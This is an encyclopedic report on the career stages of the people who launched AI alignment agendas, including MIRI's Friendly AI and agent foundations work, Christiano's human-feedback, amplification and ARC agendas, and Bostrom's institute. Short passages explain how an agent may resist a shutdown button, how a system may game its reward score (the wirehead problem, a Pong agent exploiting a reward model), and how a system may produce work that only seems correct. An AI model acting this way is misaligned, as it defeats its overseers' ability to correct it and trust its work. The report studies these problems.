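# Career stage of the people who launched major AI alignment research agendas

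## What counts as an agenda, a launch and a career stage

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. It grew out of a worry about future machines more capable than their makers, and it now also covers the language models that companies sell. Some of the people who started its main lines of research were students at the time, and others held university chairs. Their career stage matters to anyone writing the field's history, and to funders and training programmes deciding whom to back. How senior they were depends a good deal on what counts as starting a line of research, and on what "senior" means in a field this young.

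### Alignment and its agendas

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows how this differs from competence. It had learned only to predict the next piece of text, and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that it did not follow instructions. A user who typed a short list of English fruits with their French names, and then "Apple" and an arrow, could expect it to supply "Pomme". But GPT-3 would not reliably translate on request until developers applied alignment techniques.

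The word "alignment" has since spread well beyond its first users. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three meanings. "Task reliability" means that a system does what its users or developers ask. "Social judiciousness" means that a system, in use, does not create or worsen harmful trends such as misinformation. "Takeover avoidance" concerns powerful future systems that might pursue their own goals against human interests, and the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in research on this problem. Most of the agendas in this report come from takeover avoidance research, although training on human feedback, which began there, is now a standard way to make commercial models do their tasks. A history of social judiciousness would cover different founders, who may have been at different career stages.

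A research agenda is a stated problem with a proposed way of working on it, which people other than its authors then take up. One example is debate, which addresses the problem that a person cannot correct an AI system whose answers are too hard for that person to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI models argue against each other in front of a human judge. Burden and colleagues explain that the judge may be unable to work out the answer alone, but should be able to follow both sides' arguments and see which side is right. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, which other researchers can test. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field's output, lists recent debate papers by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, by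 Salman Rahman and colleagues, and by Ephraiem Sarabamoun. None of these named researchers wrote the original proposal.

Few agendas are so clearly defined. The reviewers at Arb Research treat an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations, which may share methods, aims or a circle of leaders and collaborators. They describe Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside neural networks, as very coherent. They describe "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by the companies that train them, as enormous and leaderless, and roughly estimate that it has more than 500 full-time posts. Leaderless work has no founder to study, so a study of founders leaves out a large part of what the field does.

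### Launches and founders

An agenda launches when someone first states it publicly or founds an organization to pursue it. If the two dates differ, both matter, because the same person may be a student at one and a director at the other. A founder is someone who wrote that first statement or set up the organization, not someone who joined later.

Researchers usually publish an idea some time after they have it. In this field, they share a good deal of work in private documents, which Arb Research calls "gdoc samizdat" and excludes from its survey. Dating an agenda by its publication therefore makes its founders look slightly older and better established than they were when they had the idea.

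A warning becomes an agenda only when somebody proposes a way of working on the problem and others adopt the proposal. Jha and colleagues trace the fear of machines taking control back at least to Alan Turing in 1951. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists an article of May 1960 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and cites Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's 2016 judgment that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that nobody had yet solved it. Wiener was 65 and near the end of his career, having taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for four decades. Stating the problem early does not make him the founder of alignment under this definition, because it took another forty years or more for anyone to propose a way of working on it that others adopted.

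The field's name, "alignment", plausibly came from either Russell, a tenured professor, or two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Christiano, who used to call the problem "AI control", recalls in a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* that he first encountered the word in Russell's phrase "value alignment". He also points to an early MIRI paper that defined "aligned" as reliably pursuing beneficial goals. The earliest uses that Jha and colleagues cite are a 2014 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both of MIRI, and a 2015 piece by Russell.

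Joint authorship causes a different difficulty, because leaving out some names can make a mixed team look young or old. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, follows the common practice of shortening author lists and credits the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences to "Christiano and Leike". That paper has six authors, among them Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. This report therefore treats every author of a launching statement as a candidate founder, and shortens the list only when there is some record of who did what (a note on contributions, an interview, the authors' own recollections).

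An organisation may also exist before its agenda does. MIRI opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and, by its own account, aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI says it turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003, but *A genealogy of AI safety* dates its reorientation towards risk to 2005, *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 2007 change to the mission in the institute's tax filings, and Burden and colleagues find the timing unclear. The earliest and latest of these dates are seven years apart, which is long enough for a founder to move from one career stage to the next.

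### Four measures of seniority

Age is the simplest measure of career stage. Career age is the number of years since a person's doctorate or, for people without one, since their first full-time research work. Time in alignment is the number of years since a person's first public work on alignment. Standing is the job security, staff, money and reputation that a person has through their position.

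Career age needs its alternative starting point because much of the field grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and shed academia's baggage, perhaps along with some of its strengths. In such a setting, the lack of a doctorate or tenured post is weak evidence of inexperience.

This report's working definition of an early-career researcher is a student or someone with a career age of seven years or less. An established researcher has a tenured post or a career age above fifteen years, in any field. People between the two belong to neither group. These limits are conventions, and such conventions change. The European Research Council has required applicants for its starting grants to be two to seven years past the doctorate. From 2027, according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars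 eligible for grants straight after PhD under ERC rules*, they may apply from the day they receive the doctorate until ten years afterwards. A founder with a career age of nine would be early-career under the new European rule but in neither group here.

All four measures describe the person at the time of the launch. This matters most for standing, because the founder of a successful agenda gains staff, money and reputation, and someone who is famous in 2026 may have had none of these when the first paper came out.

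The measures can differ widely for the same person, as an invented example shows. Dr Pell was born in 1980 and finished her doctorate in physics in 2008. In 2024 she resigned from a permanent post and published her first alignment paper, and in 2026 she launched an agenda on a one-year grant, with no staff. She is 46, and her career age of eighteen years makes her an established researcher, but she has worked in alignment for only two years. Her standing is lower than that of a 28-year-old who runs a team of ten at an AI company. She could sensibly apply to MATS, a mentorship programme that places people new to alignment with experienced researchers, and her mentor there might have finished a doctorate ten years after she did. One could accurately describe her as either a scientist of long experience or a newcomer without a secure job.

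Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most were under 30, and roughly 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. A researcher with two years' experience would be a beginner in most sciences, but had been in alignment longer than most respondents. Some 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, though these totals don't show how many of the leaders were under 30. Nearly all respondents were self-selected through an open invitation on the forum LessWrong, which may reach younger people more easily than professors.

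BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that relatively few people can claim five years of direct work in AI safety, and that organisations look instead for a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. In practice, they accept career age as a substitute for time in alignment. "Senior" can also refer more to standing than to age. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of documents on hiring in the field, the senior researchers in short supply are those who could mentor juniors, for instance as research managers.

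### How old the field is

Time in alignment cannot exceed the age of the field, and the age of the field depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Year | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the Singularity Institute, later MIRI | 2000 | 26 years |
| Start of professionalisation: *Superintelligence* appears | 2014 | 12 years |
| End of that period: first large funder and university centre in place | 2016 | 10 years |

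The earlier date marks the first institute that came to devote itself to the problem. The case for the later dates is that people could then start working on alignment for a living. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Burden and colleagues date the start of the field's modern era to shortly afterward. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the founding of OpenAI and a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. It lists three events in 2016: the publication of the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the decision of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to make AI safety a focus area. The field's vocabulary settled in the same years. Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and sees it as an effort to make work on existential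 risk respectable.

Funding data also support the later dating, though the numbers are imperfect. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists almost no grants before 2014 and about $128 million from 2014 to 2019. The early figure must be too low, since *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. Still, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though one $30 million grant to OpenAI accounts for most of the 2017 total. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the equivalent of 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, which means that at least half of the 2025 positions were no more than about three years old.

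A person who began full-time alignment work on the day the Singularity Institute opened would not have passed a career age of fifteen until the second half of 2015. Any established researcher who launched an agenda before then must have become established in another field. Someone who arrived with the new funding in 2015 and launched an agenda in 2018 had worked on alignment for three years, and few people had worked on it much longer.

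### Which agendas qualify as cases

An agenda qualifies if people outside the founding group have worked on it and its founders' careers are publicly documented in CVs, theses, institutional pages, interviews or their own writing. The first condition excludes proposals that only their founders pursued, which rules out most failures. The cases can therefore show who launched the agendas that caught on, but not whether a student's proposal was more or less likely to catch on than a professor's. The second condition favours people who write about themselves and people whose universities publish their CVs.

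Age has the most gaps of the four measures, because many researchers have never published a birth year. Estimating age from a graduation date would assume that everyone starts university at the same age, which is wrong for people who skipped school or came to research late. This report therefore lists an age only where the birth year is public. Where it isn't, the entry is blank and the comparison uses the other three measures.

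## The founding of MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 and had no degree when he and two funders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to speed up the development of AI. By the following summer he had written a book-length proposal for making a superhuman AI benevolent, and this proposal, rather than the institute's founding, was arguably the start of an alignment agenda. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and launched a second, mathematical agenda, whose lead author had come to the subject about a year earlier.

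### Yudkowsky and his funders

Yudkowsky was born in September 1979 and left school in the eighth grade because of chronic ill health. He taught himself and, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, never attended college. Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a good deal of writing from his teens, including the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", written in November 1996 when he was 17, and "Coding a Transhuman AI", an early attempt at designing a superhuman mind, published in 1998. In March 1999 he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians". They wanted to create intelligence greater than human, an event they called the Singularity, "as fast as possible", according to the list's announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*.

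By that autumn Yudkowsky was thinking about starting an organisation. Ten days before his twentieth birthday, he asked in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) how two futurist institutes had incorporated, recruited volunteers and found their first funders.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a full proposal, followed within months. It called for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people and redesigns itself repeatedly until it surpasses them. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnological weapons to become capable of wiping out humanity and saw AI as the way to prevent that. A nonprofit would support the work. He expected it to employ one or two full-time developers at first, and thought grants from private foundations might be its best source of early funding.

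The institute's money came from the Atkinses. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who met Yudkowsky on a futurist mailing list, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute. Atkins became the institute's director and Yudkowsky its research fellow. Yudkowsky could now work on AI full time without a degree or an academic post, and he remained the only full-time employee until March 2004. The institute took no public donations until April 2001, when it received tax-exempt status. Even in 2004, a three-month appeal raised only $35,000.

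After the institute was founded, Yudkowsky dropped much of his plan. He had meant to build an open-source industry around AI, but now expected a small private team to be enough. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI.

### When alignment became the aim

The dates given for the institute's turn to alignment range from 2000 to 2007, partly because they refer to different events: Yudkowsky's first work on the problem, his rejection of his earlier views, and changes in what the organisation did.

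A message from the time supports MIRI's later account of its original aim. Less than six weeks after the founding, a member of a mailing list asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to practise a belief system. Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify!*, quoted the exchange and added that another group was already handling conferences and publicity.

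In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, written years later, Yudkowsky described how his thinking changed. In 2000 he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, so there was no reason to delay building one. He allowed that life might turn out to be meaningless, in which case nothing would be right. Then it occurred to him that even then, some people would prefer that an AI not kill them, presumably including Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky did not want to take money for a project that his funder might have reason to regret, so he began to ask how to write a fallback morality into an AI. His relationship with Atkins therefore influenced the research, although Yudkowsky does not suggest that Atkins ever raised the matter.

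Yudkowsky tells this recollection to teach a lesson about reasoning, but the dates of his drafts fit it. According to the version history in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he put an unfinished section called "Friendly AI" online in January 2001 without linking to it from the institute's website. He released version 0.9 for open comment on 18 April and published version 1.0 on 15 June.

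The institute kept its original aim of building superhuman AI after it took up Friendly AI. Its April 2001 announcement of its tax exemption, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed Friendly AI among the subjects the institute analysed, but gave its long-term purpose as building the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI. That July the institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help build such a system, but it cancelled the project in 2003. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post from April 2004, quotes a description that still presented the institute as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Yudkowsky at first treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case his earlier philosophy was mistaken. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates his full recognition of the mistake to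 late 2002.

The institute's tax filings seem to point to an earlier turn. Timelines records that the filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But American nonprofits file this form after the year it covers, so even the first filing could reflect what Yudkowsky thought in 2001. The same wording counts against dating the turn to 2007, when the institute rewrote its mission to include safety and building a research community, because "Friendly" was already in the earlier filings.

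The later dates make more sense for the organisation. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005 and focused more on identifying and managing risks. Yet in 2008 it was still helping to fund OpenCog, a project to build general AI, under its research director, Ben Goertzel.

The most important date for a history of research agendas is 18 April 2001, when Yudkowsky first circulated the proposal. The institute's founders had created it in July 2000, but not to pursue alignment.

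### The first alignment document

*Creating Friendly AI* meets the first half of the definition of an agenda because it has a problem and a method. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He required that any solution still work as the system became far more intelligent than its makers, which ruled out methods that depended on keeping the AI limited or deceiving it. He also advised designers to assume they could not restrain it by force.

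His method was to design the system's goals and the way it revised them. He worried that a system given an internal score for doing well might learn to raise the score directly and neglect the task, which he called the "wirehead problem". He noted that Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had already had a similar problem. He also proposed a "wisdom tournament", in which the AI would simulate how it would have acted if it had been slower, less intelligent or biased. If its safeguards still worked in these simulations, its programmers would have some reason to trust them in real use.

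Yudkowsky also expected programmers to make mistakes. An ideal Friendly AI would recognise these by comparing them with what the programmers had intended, and would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better approach to the whole problem. Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the work's subject as the design of goal systems, not the design of intelligence or the choice of particular goals. This differs from the ordinary problem of getting a machine to perform a task.

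Other people were slower to take up the proposal. Goertzel and the nanotechnology writer K. Eric Drexler supplied endorsements for the opening pages, and *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, appeared on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website in May. But the institute did not name a second researcher, the British software engineer Michael Wilson, until June 2004. Yudkowsky wrote the main sequel himself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised the account of what a Friendly AI should aim for to, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The standard university textbook on AI first mentioned Friendly AI in its third edition, in December 2009. The proposal took several years to become a full research agenda, and Yudkowsky did much of the recruiting.

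Yudkowsky was early-career by every available measure when he released the proposal. He was 21 and less than a year into his career, counting from the founding of the institute. He had published no earlier work on alignment, and his standing rested on the support of one couple, the Atkinses. They co-founded the institute but did not write the proposal, so they did not found the agenda.

### The turn to mathematics

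For much of the next decade, the institute focused on attracting people. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning and AI, which led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute was not always well managed. In 2009 two former employees stole about $119,000 from it. In 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, saw a draft and largely agreed with the criticisms, especially those about past organisational competence. Muehlhauser had joined as an intern in April 2011 and become director that November.

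The institute changed direction under Muehlhauser. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection. It sold its conference the next month and changed its name to MIRI in January 2013. On 13 April, Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It held five more workshops in the series that year.

At a meeting with Karnofsky and others in October, a MIRI representative other than Yudkowsky explained that part of the reason was that newer groups had taken over community-building, rationality training and strategy research. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) also records the speaker's view that technical work got much more traction with academics. The speaker thought Yudkowsky's reasons were probably less varied.

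After the announcement, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote up the agenda in "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". Other researchers were citing it by January 2015, and it appeared in a book in 2017. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In textbook theories, an ideal agent stands outside the world it acts on and has unlimited time to think. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory for agents that are part of the world and may be able to rewrite themselves. They thought that without such a theory, nobody could be confident about how a very capable system would behave.

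### Three of its problems

The first problem is how an agent can trust a successor, or a future version of itself. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove, within a formal mathematical system, that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a more capable machine that follows the same rule. It cannot check the new machine's proofs in advance, because that would mean doing all of the new machine's reasoning itself. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the new machine proves is true.

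A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits which successors a machine can prove reliable. Write □P for "the system proves P". Löb showed that if a system can prove "if □P, then P", it can already prove P. A system that could prove "if □P, then P" for every statement P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. A machine can still prove the reliability of successors that use a weaker system, but each generation would then have to reason with a weaker system than the one before. MIRI's researchers looked for ways an agent could justifiably trust a successor at least as powerful as itself.

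The second problem is uncertainty about logical facts. In standard probability theory, a rational reasoner gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, as if working things out took no time. But someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. An agent that reasons about its own program constantly faces such questions, because what the program will do is also a mathematical fact that may take a long time to compute.

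MIRI's best-known result is in "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor released in September 2016. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if its statement proves true. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs that look for patterns in the prices and bet on them. A pricing method is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this standard, though the program in the proof is far too slow for practical use. If a pattern in provable statements is easy to spot, a logical inductor will come to price the statements correctly, often long before anyone could prove them one by one, because otherwise some trader could keep profiting from the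 error.

The third problem is getting an agent to accept correction, which MIRI's researchers called corrigibility. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because an agent that is off achieves less. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, in a paper for a January 2015 workshop. One idea they studied was to adjust the agent's scoring so that it expects the same score whether or not people press the button:

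*score if pressed = value of shutting down + compensation*

*compensation = expected value of carrying on if not pressed − expected value of shutting down if pressed*

The agent then gains nothing by preventing people from pressing the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure any machines it builds will shut down too. No scoring rule in the paper met all of its requirements.

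### Who wrote the mathematical agenda

Soares was born in 1989 and took a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University in 2011. He has no doctorate. He was a software engineer at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and MIRI announced his hiring three months later. When the agenda was in circulation in January 2015, he was about 25 and had worked in alignment for about a year. Even counting from his bachelor's degree, his career age was under four years. He became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, within eighteen months of his first workshop.

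Fallenstein was publishing with MIRI researchers by 2014, but the entries for Fallenstein's age and career age are blank. Garrabrant, listed first on "Logical Induction", had completed a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, the year before the paper came out. He was also early in his career, but he had academic training that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had.

By January 2015, Yudkowsky was 35 and had a career age of about fourteen years, just short of an established researcher's. He had worked in alignment for nearly fourteen years, longer than almost anyone else. He co-wrote the corrigibility paper but not the agenda itself. Soares was a newcomer when the agenda launched, but he and the other newcomers had taken up questions that Yudkowsky had raised.

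The group was also so small that losing a few researchers could stall a line of work. In July 2016 MIRI announced another agenda, on aligning systems built with machine learning. A year later MIRI said it would do relatively little work on that agenda because Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and Critch was on leave.

### Bostrom's route through Oxford

Nick Bostrom reached the same concerns by a more conventional route. He was born in 1973, received his doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000, taught at Yale and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there to study large questions about humanity's prospects. AI was one of several risks the institute considered, so its founding did not launch an alignment agenda the way *Creating Friendly AI* did.

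In 2005 Bostrom had a doctorate, a publication record and the backing of a famous university, which gave him much better standing than Yudkowsky had in 2001. But he was about 32 and had a career age of five years, so he also belongs in the early-career group. The two founders differed more in the kind of career they had than in career stage.

Their organisations were always closely connected. Bostrom joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in October 2004, before he had an institute of his own, and later co-edited a book on global catastrophic risks for which Yudkowsky wrote two chapters. MIRI staff also contributed to his *Superintelligence*. When it came out in 2014, Bostrom was 41 and had directed an Oxford research institute for nearly nine years.

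### How the agenda ended

Outside judgements of the mathematical work were mixed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it rated highly had reviewed "Logical Induction" very positively. Three months before the second grant, Daniel Dewey, who oversaw this area at Open Philanthropy, had published the case for MIRI's approach as he understood it and explained why he found other approaches more promising, such as training systems to reason as people do.

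MIRI was also losing confidence in its own research. In 2017 its leaders came to think smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started a second programme that relied more on engineering. From 2018 they kept most new research private by default, which makes that programme hard for outsiders to assess. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, reported that the directions begun in 2017 had progressed too slowly and that MIRI needed to change its approach.

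According to MIRI's later history of itself, its leaders became pessimistic in 2020 about whether either the field or MIRI's existing research would "bear fruit in time". They no longer expected mathematical work like "Logical Induction" (2016) to produce a usable method before companies built the systems it was meant for, though its theorems are still sound and Garrabrant went on publishing mathematical work on agents in 2020 and 2021. Lack of money does not explain the change, since two donors gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $20 million in May 2021.

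In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, MIRI moved much of its effort into public communication. Soares became its president and Bourgon its chief executive. MIRI now argues that the only reasonable response to the risk is to stop developing AI until someone has solved the alignment problem. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, the founders of its two agendas, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

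## Paul Christiano's agendas: human feedback and eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano co-wrote the paper that launched one alignment agenda in 2017, the year he finished his doctorate, and launched another in 2021 as the head of his own research organisation. The 2017 agenda, human feedback, is about training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. The 2021 agenda, eliciting latent knowledge, is about getting an AI system to report what it has worked out when nobody can check the answer. By then Christiano was far better established, but his career age was only four years.

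### A student who already knew the field

Christiano was studying mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he started writing about advanced AI. In December 2010 he posted a proposal on LessWrong for using encryption to confine an untrusted AI. Confinement leaves the AI's aims unchanged, so it is not quite alignment. But in April 2012, shortly before he graduated, he published an attempt to define a safe goal for a very powerful AI mathematically. The goal was, roughly, to do whatever a particular person would choose after almost unlimited time to think. He was therefore working on alignment by 2012.

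Christiano did his PhD at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, a theoretical computer scientist. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a short profile in his own words, lists the field of his PhD as statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data. His thesis was about programs that learn from many users, some of whom give dishonest feedback.

Christiano kept working on alignment as a student. After MIRI's November 2012 workshop, he, Yudkowsky and two others drafted a paper on how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others. In an essay that year on "prosaic AI alignment", he wrote that developers could plausibly reach human-level AI by joining a large neural network to simple machinery such as memory and training the result by trial and error. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano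 (2026) called the essay a good description of AI in 2026. This is his own assessment, but he wrote the essay before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

By June 2017 Christiano had about five years in alignment. Soares had about one when he wrote MIRI's mathematical agenda.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. This works well for games that keep score. A formula that rewards cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is much harder to write, and a program may maximise a crude formula without doing what people want.

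People could supply the reward themselves, but these programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can afford to watch it all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second neural network, a reward model, to predict what a person would prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
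2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and these add up to a total. The gap between two totals determines the predicted choice:

*probability of preferring clip A = e^(total for A) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))*

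Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives clip A about 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Since people make mistakes, the calculation also includes an assumed 10% chance that any given answer was random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent performed nearly as well after 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Some of the evidence was weak, because each result with human raters came from a single training run and a co-author did the rating for two of the tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of them but failed to beat the first level of Q*bert.

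In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and do it again. Nobody had a formula for rewarding a backflip, so Christiano and his coauthors trained the robot by comparing 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour.

The paper also contains an early example of a problem that has affected the method since. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that earned the predicted reward even though it was playing badly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

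The basic method was older than the 2017 paper. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had used people's preferences to learn rewards in 2012, in much simpler settings, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they were following the same approach. W. Bradley Knox helped to pioneer this line of work as a doctoral student, well before it reached alignment. He and Peter Stone published a related method, TAMER, in 2009, and he wrote his thesis on learning from human reward in 2012. Christiano and colleagues also placed their method within a framework for learning human goals that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others had proposed in 2016.

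Christiano and his co-authors made human feedback practical for training large neural networks by having people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. They also presented this method as a step towards telling powerful systems what people actually want. This is why the 2017 paper, rather than the earlier work, counts as the launch of an alignment agenda.

### Six authors at two companies

The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Its acknowledgements do not divide the credit among the six authors, so all six are candidate founders.

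| Author | Position in June 2017 | Doctorate | Career age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Researcher, OpenAI | Berkeley, 2017 | 0 |
| Jan Leike | Researcher, DeepMind | Australian National University, 2016 | About 1 |
| Tom Brown | No employer listed | None | About 1 or 2 |
| Miljan Martic | Staff, DeepMind | | |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | Lugano, 2008 | 9 |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher, OpenAI | Princeton, 2011 | 6 |

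Four of the six were early-career, and none was an established researcher. Legg was between the two stages, and Martic's entries are blank. The four early-career researchers had quite different backgrounds. Leike had spent six months as a postdoctoral fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and, like Legg, had done his doctorate under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. Brown had come to AI research from software start-ups. Amodei had trained as a biophysicist and worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, so he had more experience than the label "early-career" suggests.

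Legg was far more senior than the others, since he had co-founded one of the two companies. The experiments were cheap enough for a university group. By the paper's estimate, one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage. The companies probably contributed mainly salaried time and colleagues who already knew how to train large networks.

### Amplification and debate

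Human feedback works only if people can recognise good behaviour. Most people can judge a backflip, but few can quickly tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct. If raters reward whatever looks right, a capable system may learn to produce work that seems correct but isn't.

Debate, which Christiano helped propose in 2018, was one response to this problem. Another was amplification, which he described in a paper with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei that October. In amplification, a person tackles a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing these to copies of an AI system. Developers then train the system to give on its own the answers that the person and the copies reached together. The improved system can help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The method depends on whether hard questions break down into parts that a person can manage.

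Christiano had described amplification on his blog by 2016, so by the definition used here he launched that agenda as a doctoral student. Debate's lead author, Geoffrey Irving, was more experienced. He had finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2007 and worked on film animation, so his career age was about eleven.

Christiano later led OpenAI's language model alignment team. In 2021 he, Leike and others trained a model to summarise whole books, using human feedback and a method close to amplification. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so that raters could judge each step without reading the book. The following year Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the method spread through the industry.

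### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to concentrate on theory. That April, he said in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was working full-time on a new nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC studied "intent alignment", or getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started in April 2021 and published its first technical report that December. Christiano was early-career at both dates, although he had worked on alignment for nine years and had gone from new graduate to team leader to director. At the start of 2022, *ARC is hiring!* listed only two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu.

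When Xu co-wrote the December report, he had been at ARC for at most eight months. His career-age entry is blank. The third author, Ajeya Cotra, had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2016. She has no doctorate, and her career age counted from that job was about five, so she was early-career too.

### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a story about a diamond in a vault to explain their problem. An AI system runs the vault's defences, and the owner can see the room only through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions that lead to footage people like.

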